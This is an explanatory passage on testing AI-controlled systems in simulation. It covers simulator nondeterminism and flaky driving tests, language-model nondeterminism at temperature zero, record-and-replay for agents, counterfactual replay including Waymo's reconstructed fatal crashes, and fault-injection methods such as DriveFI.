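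They recorded the position of each car and pedestrian every 0.1 seconds. For each one at each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of its position across the repeats, then reported the largest value.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all data | Before any collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
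| A car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Collisions and a heavily loaded computer made the variation worse. About five seconds after a car hit the pedestrian, even a second car that had not been involved began to stray. Giving CARLA priority over the other programs reduced the effect of the load but didn't remove it. In earlier trials, Unreal's settings for more deterministic behaviour had made no significant difference.

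Chance and colleagues proposed a tolerance of 1 cm for tests in towns. A tolerance of 1 metre would be too coarse to separate a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would flag harmless rounding. CARLA stayed within 1 cm only when each run was stopped at the first collision and the load was kept at 75% or less. Chance and colleagues say the tolerance and load limit are specific to their case, and recommend that other teams measure their own systems.

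They reported the largest deviation because an average would hide rare outliers. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three strayed by more than about 10 cm. But a standard deviation also averages over runs. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 cm off and the rest agree, the standard deviation is only about 0.55 cm, which is within the tolerance. A tester who cares about single runs should also check the largest distance between any two runs.

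### How often driving tests are flaky

A difference of a few centimetres matters only if it changes the result of a test. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens. They ran each test ten times in five combinations of simulator, driving software and scenario. In CARLA, they fixed the traffic lights, the type of every other vehicle and the seed that controls the traffic. They used synchronous mode in both simulators. Four of the combinations had up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other cars, so the table gives a range.

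| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Share that both passed and failed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks and a conventional controller) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, small town with traffic | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

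Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is more prone to flaky results than CARLA. But the two simulators used different built-in autopilots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. The last two rows are more informative because they share a simulator and an autopilot. Most of the flakiness in those rows came with the traffic, the junction and the extra requirements. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot was steadier than Transfuser because its conventional controller can correct small errors from the neural networks.

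Flakiness also affects how many failures a tester finds. In the BeamNG town, running each test once revealed 240 tests in which the car left its lane, while running each test ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 669. In a deterministic simulator, the nine extra runs would have produced the same results as the first.

Osikowicz and colleagues used a broader definition in their 2025 study. They ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a later version of Transfuser, and counted violations of eight safety rules. In 40 scenarios, or 31%, the counts differed between runs. A different count doesn't always turn a pass into a failure, so they call these scenarios potentially flaky. In one, the car met another car at a junction. It got through safely in one run, got stuck in a second, and hit the other car in a third.

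The results varied most in one scenario, for a different reason. The car behaved consistently, driving through a street barrier in every run, but the number of collisions CARLA reported to the test oracle ranged from zero to five. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect a bug in the collision sensor.

In a follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested a newer version of CARLA with 220 short scenarios, and 96 of them (43.6%) were flaky. The scenarios were different from those in the earlier study, so the higher figure doesn't show that CARLA had become less repeatable. Collisions with other vehicles, perhaps the most important thing to test, were among the results that varied most.

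They also compared the sensor data and driving commands from repeated runs, step by step. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings. They conclude that the main cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario, although rendering could also explain differences in the first camera images.

Their similarity score fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds, but small differences can produce a score this low. The score multiplies together the similarity of every set of readings and every command so far. At 20 steps a second, 12 seconds contain 480 of these, so an average match of 99.5% is enough to bring the score down to about 9% (0.995⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09). In 124 scenarios, the differences never changed the count of violations.

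MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, had a much smaller share of flaky scenarios: none of 200 in the 2025 study and 3 of 1,000 in the follow-up. In the 2025 study, MetaDrive at first failed to reset properly between scenarios. Once Osikowicz and colleagues reset it explicitly before each run, even every vehicle's path repeated exactly.

One recommendation is to check a simulator before using it by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes a run, the minimum takes 25 hours. The check will find scenarios whose results often vary between runs, but it will probably miss rare outliers. A scenario that goes wrong in three of every 1,000 runs has only about a 3% chance of going wrong in any of the ten.

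### Why a language model can answer differently at temperature zero

A run won't repeat exactly if the controller's answers change, even if the simulator is perfectly repeatable. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

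Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the calculations a language model uses to produce an answer generally give exactly the same result when repeated on a GPU with the same inputs. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times, for example, gave the same result each time. When a model's answers vary, the cause is usually not the unpredictable order in which the GPU's cores finish, though this is a common explanation.

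The main cause is the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. A large batch can keep every core busy with whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the results. This groups the numbers differently and changes the rounding, as with the three heaters. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a tester can't see or control.

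A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

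The tank controller's commands are much shorter, and the right one is clear for most temperatures, but the controller has to answer 1,440 times a day. If one command in 1,000 changed at random between runs, about 76% of simulated days would include at least one changed command. Models that reason at length before answering are more prone to such changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in their early tokens can lead to different lines of reasoning and affect accuracy.

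The remedy is to group the numbers in the same way whatever the batch size. For example, to combine 1,000 items from the earlier text, the software always splits them into three groups of 256 and one of 232, instead of adjusting the group size to the number of free cores. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

This method makes the model run more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on this method the same month to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

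If the simulator pauses while waiting for each answer, slower answers only make the test longer. If each answer slowed by as much as the improved version's answers did in that test, simulating a day for the tank would take just under two hours instead of 72 minutes.

Even with a fixed grouping, the number and type of GPUs can change a model's answers, so a tester has to keep the same hardware as well. Someone who uses a model through a company's server usually can't control the grouping or the hardware. The practical alternative is to save every answer during the first run and feed the saved answers back when repeating it.

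### Exact repetition and realism

Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, meaning how closely repeated results agree, from accuracy, meaning how close their average is to the true value. A deterministic simulator is perfectly precise but can be inaccurate. If a simulated tank loses no heat, a controller that never switches the heater back on after the first warm-up will pass every time, so repeating the test adds no evidence that the controller works.

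Making a simulator deterministic can hide a failure. In one of Amini and colleagues' tests, a car hit a bicycle in some runs and narrowly missed it in others. A deterministic simulator would have produced only one of these outcomes. If that outcome had been the near miss, the test would have passed every time, although a tiny change could have caused a crash.

Flaky tests can be worth investigating, though researchers have sometimes simply removed them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, removed the 1% to 5% of tests that proved flaky. But when Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, only one showed something physically impossible, the streets disappearing from under the car. The others showed unstable control or small differences in driving, some of which may point to real faults.

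It is better to remove the accidental variation and add variation on purpose. For the tank, a tester could use a seeded random number generator to set the starting temperature, the sensor noise and the times when people use hot water, then run the test with hundreds of different seeds. The runs would differ, as days in a real house do, but the tester could repeat any failure exactly by reusing its seed.

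This still leaves errors in the simulator itself. Running the same test on two simulators can reveal some of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes this approach and treats a result as more reliable when the simulators agree. The approach fails when the simulators share a mistake. For example, two tank simulators that both assume the water is the same temperature throughout would both miss dangerously hot water at the top.

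## What can a replayed run show?

Replaying a run means running a recorded episode again, either unchanged or with one element altered. Engineers do this to find the cause of a failure, to check that a repaired version no longer fails, or to test whether one event or decision was responsible. Their purpose determines which parts of the run they take from the recording and which they compute again.

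| Purpose | Taken from the recording | Computed afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a failure to debug it | Sensor readings, the AI model's outputs, device replies, clock times and seeds | Only the ordinary program code around the model |
| Check that a new version no longer fails | The starting state, the seeds, and outside events such as someone running a bath | The new controller's decisions and the plant's response |
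| Test whether one element caused the failure | Everything before the altered element, and outside events after it | The altered element and everything it can affect |

Suppose the tank's heater stays on past 62 °C and the water reaches 70 °C. To debug this, the engineer needs the language model's original replies, because the model may answer differently if asked again. With the saved replies, the engineer can step through the surrounding code and may find that it discarded an "off" command because of a stray space.

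The saved replies can't show whether new instructions would have prevented the model's mistake, because the model produced them under the old instructions. Testing the new instructions requires running the model again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats re-running a prompt a month later as a new experiment, since models hosted by other companies change over time.

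### Saving replies and matching them to requests

Most recent replay tools are for software agents, programs in which a language model calls outside services. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes one such tool, agrepl. It puts a proxy between the agent and the network, and the proxy saves every request and reply, including those to and from the language model. During a replay, agrepl blocks the network, computes a key from each new request and returns the saved reply with the same key.

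Mudasiru proves that replay under this scheme is deterministic, and reports a perfect fidelity score in 250 replays of five workloads. The median step took 98.3% less time because nothing had to wait for a model or a server. The documentation for agrepl describes replay as a lookup, not a re-execution. The 250 replays are evidence that the lookup works, but they don't show how the agent would have behaved if a reply had been different. Interception at this point captures only what crosses the network, so if a program reads the local clock or generates random numbers, the tester has to record those separately.

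Serving saved replies in their original order is simpler than matching them to requests by content, but it breaks easily. In an example from *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a new version makes two harmless read requests in the opposite order, so each request receives the other's reply. Matching by content avoids this. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the key used to look up a model's saved reply covers the entire request, including the messages, the model's name and the available tools.

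The tank's replay has to match each request by its place in the run as well as its content, because the controller sends the same "read temperature" request 1,440 times a day and the right reply depends on the time of the request. The method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) matches requests this way. A new controller might request an extra reading at 7:00:30, when the recording has none. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for such unmatched calls. For the tank, stopping the replay is safer than returning the nearest reading, which could hide that the new controller has begun to behave differently.

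### When a matching replay hides a different state

A replay can match the recording on everything the tester checks and still be in a different state. Liu and Lu studied this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), using AppWorld, a benchmark in which language models write code to operate simulated everyday apps. They took all 71 failed runs from an older set by GPT-4o and reran the recorded code without calling the model. One set-up used the documented seed, and the other reset the random number generator to that seed before every interaction. They replayed each run twice in each set-up, and both replays had to match.

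| What had to match | Documented seed only | Generator reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and the oracle's verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches came from logins. AppWorld chooses each login token's expiry time at random, and with only the documented seed, 25 runs first differed from the recording there. When Liu and Lu let these runs continue, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and one did not finish in time. Four other runs reached the same verdict as the recording but ended with different databases. A matching verdict is weak evidence here because all 71 runs had failed, and a run can fail in many states.

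One run passed every check in both set-ups, but the random number generators ended at different positions. When Liu and Lu then sent an identical password-reset request to each set-up, the printed responses matched but the stored reset codes differed. The login tokens also differed. After a logout, a request to change a playlist succeeded in one replay and failed in the other.

The test oracle caused a separate problem when it ran in the same process as the simulated apps. It redirected some of the program's references from the output databases to the input databases, so results exported afterwards could contain the wrong data. Exporting at that point would have reduced the number of matching runs from 68 to 58, although the oracle's verdicts were not shown to be wrong. Liu and Lu corrected all ten exports by keeping references to the original output, and they recommend saving a copy of the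 state before the oracle runs.

These lessons also apply to physical control. A tank controller's hidden state includes its timers, any average it keeps of past readings, and the language model's message history. An oracle can disturb a simulated tank by reading the thermometer through the same function as the controller. If that function adds random noise, each check uses up a random draw and changes every later reading.

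Resetting the random number generator before every interaction wouldn't work for the tank, because every reading would then have the same error, as if the thermometer always read, say, 0.3 °C too high. Liu and Lu don't recommend it as a general rule either. A software tester can restore a saved database exactly, but can't return 100 kg of real water to an earlier state with the same currents and warm layers. Replaying the tank's response therefore requires a simulated plant.

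### Where the recorded temperatures stop being valid

A saved database reply is still correct if the agent hasn't changed the data. A saved temperature reading depends on every earlier heater command, so it can become wrong as soon as a new controller gives a different command.

The failed run starts with the heater on and the water at 59.4 °C. The old controller never switches the heater off, but the new one does at minute 10, when it reads 62.1 °C. With the tank losing 140 watts to the room, the recorded temperature and the real water temperature would then diverge as follows.

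| Minute | Recorded temperature | Temperature with the heater off from minute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.1 °C | 62.1 °C |
| 20 | 64.7 °C | 61.9 °C |
| 30 | 67.4 °C | 61.7 °C |
| 40 | 70.1 °C | 61.5 °C |

The new controller would fail an open-loop replay because the recorded water temperature reaches 70 °C, even though the controller was right to send "off". It might also detect that the water is warming with the heater off and report a stuck heater. That report would be reasonable given the recorded readings, but in a real tank the heater would not be stuck. The replay is still useful for showing that the new controller sends "off" at minute 10, when the old one did not. After that, the new controller is responding to readings that would not have occurred if it had been controlling the tank.

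*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly software-repair agents diverge from a recorded run. The experiment rebuilt each run up to a chosen step, then continued it with a different language model and, as a control, with the original model. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's first command differed from the recording in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6% and 35% for the two original models. After this early switch, 92–97% of the decisions evaluated by replay would have been evaluated in a state that never occurred. After a switch at 70%, the share was 61–66%.

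These percentages won't transfer to the tank. Its controller has only two heater commands, so two versions may agree for hours and then differ near a threshold. The models in the experiment were also small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often replay gives the wrong final result.

### Handing over to a plant model

To fix this, the tester can replay the recording up to the decision, then let a closed-loop simulator compute what follows. For the tank, the simulator has to start with the recorded water temperature and heater state, and the controller with its message history and timers as they stood at minute 10. *Repair or Resample?* guarantees a faithful reconstruction only up to the point where replay ends, and only if the program is deterministic and the tester has restored or isolated any outside state that matters.

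After the hand-over, errors in the plant model affect the result. A model without heat loss would still correctly show that switching off the heater at minute 10 prevents overheating. But it couldn't test whether the new controller switches the heater back on when the real tank would need heat again, after about 3.4 hours.

Outside events also have to continue after the hand-over. This is difficult because a sensor reading combines what the controller did with what happened around it. Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, separate the two for drones and small ground vehicles by comparing the recorded movement with the movement a model predicts. In a simplified version for the tank, let f(T, u) be the next temperature the model predicts from temperature T and heater command u. The outside disturbance in minute t is

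dₜ = Tₜ₊₁ − f(Tₜ, uₜ),

and the altered run, marked with a dash, adds the same disturbance to its own prediction:

T′ₜ₊₁ = f(T′ₜ, u′ₜ) + dₜ.

If the heater should have warmed the water by 0.27 °C in a given minute but the recording shows a fall of 0.50 °C, the disturbance is the difference, −0.77 °C, perhaps because someone ran a bath. If the run is altered so that the heater is off in that minute, the water cools by 0.79 °C, which is the same 0.77 °C disturbance plus 0.02 °C of heat loss to the room.

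If nothing is altered, this calculation reproduces the recording exactly even when the model is wrong, because dₜ absorbs the error. Reproducing the recording is therefore no evidence that an altered run is right. Suppose the real heater delivers 1.5 kW and the model assumes 2 kW. The 0.5 kW shortfall then appears in dₜ as a disturbance of −0.07 °C a minute. When the new controller switches the heater off, the replay still applies that disturbance, so the simulated water cools more than four times too fast. A better check is to make the same change on the real equipment, and Choi and colleagues report that their altered replays closely resembled such real tests.

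In one example from Choi and colleagues, an attacker raises a delivery drone's control setting from 0.6 to 5.7. Nothing happens for several days, until the drone makes a sharp turn in a strong wind and crashes. A replay without the wind doesn't reproduce the crash. If the replay includes the recorded disturbances, an investigator can undo the setting changes one at a time to find which reversal prevents the crash. The researchers tested the method on four real and two virtual vehicles with 1,194 attack instances, and report that it found the causes without false positives.

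Choosing how far back to restart a run involves a trade-off. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts a failed driving simulation only one minimum reaction time before the failure, because an earlier start could produce a completely different drive. The late start keeps the dangerous situation intact, but it can't show whether a better decision half a minute earlier would have avoided it.

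If the original episode was a simulation, the tester can run the whole scene again without a hand-over. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) runs each scene three times in the driving simulator CARLA. The first run includes an event involving another road user. The second changes only the car's action, and the third keeps that change but leaves out the event. Comparing the first two runs isolates the effect of the action, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the event.

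### Re-simulating fatal crashes

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has used the hand-over method on its test drives. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company used the real log up to the moment a safety driver intervened, then simulated the next few seconds to see what the car would have done. Errors have little time to build up in such a short simulation.

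*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to crashes between human drivers, for which no such logs existed. Of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, 72 had enough records, a suitable road map and a vehicle that Waymo's software could replace. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the movements from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why.

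If Waymo's software had simply replaced the human driver in the simulation, it would have avoided many crashes by luck. For example, if the human had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit would have reached the junction later, when it was empty. Scanlon and colleagues therefore timed the simulated car so that it would have collided with the other road user if neither reacted. The car started far enough back that the other road user was out of its sensors' range. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result, though the five results differed little.

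| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected action led to the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The original drivers in the first row had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic. The software avoided these crashes by driving normally, so its perfect score is little evidence of how it drives in an emergency. The second row is a harder test. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the software had little chance to avoid the collision.

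The other road user in these simulations follows a fixed course and never reacts, so part of the test is still open-loop. Scanlon and colleagues regard this as generally cautious, because real drivers often brake before a crash. The results also depend on one reconstruction of each crash and on Waymo's tests of its own software, and Scanlon and colleagues warn against reading them as a full estimate of safety. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) presents a newer method in which the other vehicle still follows a predetermined path. Waymo now also has direct evidence from public roads. In March 2026, it reported that its rate of crashes with serious injury or worse was 92% below its human benchmark.

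### Cutting a failing run down to what matters

A recording of a failure can contain far more input than is needed to reproduce it. Delta debugging shortens the recording automatically by removing part of the input, running the test again and keeping the shorter version if the failure remains. The usual method runs the test once per attempt. If the failure occurs only sometimes, a passing run could mean that the removed part was essential or that the failure didn't occur that time by chance.

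Valle and colleagues adapted the method for such tests. They illustrate it with a rover that follows a route of 20 points and leaves the track at point 17. The algorithm discards everything after point 17 and starts the rover at point 9. The failure still occurs, so the algorithm moves the start to point 13, where the failure occurs again, and then to point 15, where it does not. The algorithm then restores part of the removed route and ends with points 14 to 17.

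Before shortening anything, the algorithm runs the original input repeatedly and groups similar failures, so that it doesn't end up chasing a different one. By default it targets the largest group. It then runs each shortened input 30 times and applies two checks:

- **Frequency.** The odds of the failure in the original, divided by the odds in the shortened input, must be at most 1.68. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened input passes this check with 12 failures but not with 11.
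- **Character.** A statistical test must find no significant difference between the failures, for example in where the rover leaves the track. This check is weak when there are few failures to compare.

Doing thirty runs per attempt is slow, so a faster version usually does only one. It runs the full check when that run doesn't reproduce the failure, and again before accepting the final input. If the full check fails, the algorithm goes back to an earlier, longer input. Another version looks for natural starting points, such as moments when every lift is stationary with its doors open.

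Valle and colleagues tried this on lifts serving up to 6,558 passengers a day, a rover on three model racing circuits, and a robot arm controlled by the AI model GR00T. The table gives the range of averages for the version that uses natural starting points. Each full check took 30 runs.

| System | Reduction in time needed to reach the failure | Runs of the shortened input that reproduced it | Time to find the shortened input |
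|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts, six days of traffic | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover, three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
| Robot arm, three long tasks | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

The robot arm's reduction is the same for every task because the algorithm always reached the smallest number of actions it was allowed to keep. Using fewer repeats saved time but could produce a worse result. On one rover circuit, the shortened inputs reproduced the failure in 56% of runs when the algorithm used 10 repeats, compared with 100% when it used 30. Using 40 repeats took longer in every case, with no consistent benefit.

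The shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. Valle and colleagues suggest that a shorter run gives random variation less time to build up. A shortened run may also fail more often because it starts so close to the failure that nothing can prevent it. If a tank test starts at 69.9 °C with the heater on, the water passes 70 °C before the next reading, whatever the controller does. The test fails every time, but it no longer includes the wrong decision at 62 °C. A controller that is known to work would also fail this test, so running one will reveal the problem.

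An input that passes this check is also a better test of a repair. If the original failure occurs in half of all runs, a repair that does nothing has a 50% chance of passing a single run. With a shortened input that fails 96% of the time, the chance is 4%.

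## How are faults chosen and injected?

Replaying a failure requires a recording of it. To learn how a controller responds to a broken thermometer before one breaks, engineers use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault at a chosen place, time and strength.

### The anatomy of a fault

A tester defines a fault by its place, type, start, duration and strength. A simulator can carry out "from 7:00, the thermometer reads 57 °C for 30 minutes", whereas "the thermometer fails" is too vague to repeat. The fault can also start at an event, such as the water passing 60 °C, so that it occurs at the same point in every controller's work. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines faults in a driverless car's route commands in nearly the same way, but adds the hazard the tester expects, so that the tester can check afterwards whether it occurred.

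*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) gives formulas for eight types of signal fault. In the table, h(t) is the correct reading at time t, and the water's true temperature is 60 °C.

| Type | Faulty reading | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at | b | 57 °C, whatever the water does |
| Offset | h(t) + b | 57 °C, always 3 °C too low |
| Gain | g × h(t) | 57 °C, always 5% too low |
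| Delay | h(t − τ) | About 57 °C, the temperature ten minutes ago |
| Drift | h(t) + d(t) | 57 °C after an hour, and falling further behind |
| Noise | h(t) + n(t) | 59.2 °C, then 60.7 °C |
| Spike | h(t) + s(t) | 20 °C for one reading |
| Packet loss | h(t), or sometimes zero or nothing | No reading at 7:05 |

The first five faults can all produce a reading of 57 °C, but they affect the tank differently. With the offset, the controller switches the heater off when the water is really at 65 °C, which is too warm but not dangerous. With the stuck thermometer, the controller never switches the heater off.

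### From the sensor to the plant

A sensor fault changes what the controller measures. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) shifts the recorded position and angle of a car's cameras to imitate a misaligned mount. It does this on a test rig that runs real driving computers against the simulator CARLA.

Faults in the communication link delay, lose or reorder messages. The same rig can delay camera images until the driving software discards them. The car completed 97% of its overtaking runs when 1% of images were lost, but only 55% when 10% were lost. When it only had to follow another vehicle, it completed 94% of runs even with 10% of images lost. The harm from a fault therefore depends on what the machine is doing at the time.

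An engineer can also corrupt the AI model's computation. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in a randomly chosen language model weight, one of the stored numbers that determine the model's answers, and leaves the error in place for the whole run. In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) changed the values of individual neurons and weights in a driving network. Such an error may have no effect on the output. To be sure that the machine receives a wrong command, a tester can change the command itself, for example by replacing the tank controller's "off" with "on".

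With an actuator fault, the command is right but the machine doesn't carry it out properly. The tank's heater might stay on after an "off" command because its switch contacts have welded together. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) adds friction to a robot's joints. The robot could still physically do its tasks, but its success rate fell substantially because its arm no longer moved as it had during the AI model's training.

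Finally, a tester can change the plant itself. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters the friction of the objects that a simulated robot arm handles. For the tank, a tester could remove half the water. The remaining 50 kg would warm by 0.57 °C a minute, twice as fast as before, so the controller would have half as long to correct a mistake.

### The steps of a campaign

A fault-injection campaign is a planned series of runs. For each fault, the tester goes through the following steps:

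1. **Reference run.** Run the scenario without the fault, from the same starting state and with the same seeds. If the simulator isn't deterministic, several reference runs are needed to show the normal variation.
2. **Injection.** Start the scenario again and introduce the fault at the chosen moment.
3. **Monitoring.** Record the true temperature as well as the reported one, along with every command, and confirm that the fault took effect.
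4. **Comparison.** Find where the run departs from the reference run, and by how much.
5. **Classification.** Decide whether the fault had no effect, caused a harmless change, triggered an alarm or led to a hazard.

Confirming the fault matters because the fault delivered can differ from the one requested. Suppose a tester wants to block the tank controller's "off" command between 7:00 and 7:10, but the controller sends no such command in that time. The run passes without the fault ever occurring. Tian and colleagues check each fault against evidence from the run, such as changed inputs or the timing of commands. Their campaigns covered 74 combinations of task, AI model and fault type, but only 63 produced valid evidence.

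Safety is also classified separately from success. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule. In one example, an arm let go of an object before the other arm was ready to take it, and the handover still counted as a success.

### A thermometer stuck at 57 °C

Suppose the tank's water is at 57 °C with the heater on when the thermometer sticks. The controller keeps reading 57 °C, which is below its 58 °C threshold, so it leaves the heater on. Ignoring heat loss, the water temperature after t minutes is

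T = 57 + 0.287 × t.

After 30 minutes the water is at about 65.6 °C. If the fault ends then, the controller reads the true temperature and switches the heater off. The water never reached 70 °C, so the test passes. If the fault lasts 60 minutes, the water reaches about 74.2 °C and the test fails.

The fault becomes dangerous only if it lasts more than about 45 minutes, or about 49 minutes if the tank loses 140 watts to the room. If every fault in a campaign lasted half an hour, the controller would appear to handle a stuck thermometer even though it never detects one.

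A controller that checks after ten minutes whether the reading has risen could switch the heater off at about 60 °C, however long the fault lasted. Both controllers would get the same result in a 30-minute test that checks only whether the water stays below 70 °C.

### Why random faults seldom cause harm

The simplest way to choose faults is at random, but most random faults have little effect on a control system. For example, a single wrong reading of 57 °C leaves the tank's heater on for at most an extra minute, which adds about 0.3 °C before the next reading corrects the mistake.

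Trying every fault instead quickly becomes impractical. The thermometer could stick at 57 °C starting at any of the 1,440 minutes in a day and stay stuck for 1 to 60 minutes, which gives 86,400 possible faults. If each simulated day takes 72 minutes to run, testing them all would take nearly 12 years.

A guided search uses knowledge of the system to decide which faults are worth simulating. For the tank, the heating equation is enough. Even water already at 62 °C needs about 28 minutes to reach 70 °C, so the tester can discard every shorter fault without running it. The tester can then concentrate the remaining simulations on durations near the limit, where a small change decides the result.

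Driving has no such simple equation, and much of the early work on guided injection dealt with this problem. The forerunner of that work was a tool called AVFI. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used it in CARLA to inject faults into the sensor data, hardware, timing and network weights of a car driven by a single neural network. They measured how often the car finished its journey and how many traffic violations it committed per kilometre. Violations rose significantly when commands reached the car late, though the longest delay they tested was only 30 frames, or two seconds.

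### DriveFI: predicting which faults matter

The same group then built DriveFI and tested it on two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*). They counted a hazard when the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

They began with random faults. In 2,400 runs with DriveAV, they flipped one or two bits in its graphics processor's calculations. About 1.9% of these faults changed a driving command, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. They also corrupted single outputs in both driving systems, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum for one frame. None of the roughly 5,000 random injections, made over several weeks, led to a hazard.

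Jha and colleagues explain that the software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error has little time to affect the car. Other parts of the software smooth out sudden changes, and the car usually has enough space ahead to recover from a mistake. Some hazards did appear when they held the throttle at its maximum for 20 or 30 consecutive frames, or about three to four seconds at 7.5 frames a second.

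To find single-frame faults that could cause a hazard, they needed a measure of how close the car was to danger. They defined its safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is greater than zero, both along the road and sideways.

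In one of their examples, the car is travelling at 33.5 metres a second when another vehicle moves into its lane and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. If the car brakes at, say, 5 metres per second squared, it needs 33.5² / (2 × 5) ≈ 112 metres to stop. Driving 0.3 metres a second faster adds 2 metres to the stopping distance, which uses up the whole margin. A brief burst of throttle that would have been harmless a moment earlier can now cause a collision.

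DriveFI predicts such cases with a Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from each one to those it directly influences. The arrows follow the structure of the driving software, from the objects it perceives, through its planned and final commands, to the car's movement. The network covers three successive moments. For each variable, it gives a range of likely values centred on a weighted sum of the variables that influence it. Jha and colleagues estimated the weights from simulated drives with and without random faults.

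The search then works as follows:

1. DriveFI runs a scenario without faults and records every variable in each frame.
2. It takes a frame in which δ is greater than zero and one of 41 fault types, such as maximum throttle or a pedestrian missing from the list of detected objects.
3. In the network, it sets the affected variable to the faulty value and removes the arrows leading into it. Variables that the fault can't influence keep their recorded values.
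4. It calculates the car's most likely speed and direction one frame later, and from these the new stopping distance and δ.
5. If the predicted δ is zero or less, the fault goes on a list for full simulation.

Removing the arrows is essential because full throttle in normal driving usually means the road is clear. If the arrows stayed, setting the throttle to full would also make a clear road more probable in the network, and the prediction would not show the danger.

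Jha and colleagues applied this to three Apollo scenarios of 2,400 frames each, which allow 295,200 different faults. DriveFI identified 561 of these as safety-critical in under four hours. Simulating those 561 took about another 54 hours, and 460 (82%) did cause a hazard. Nearly all the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

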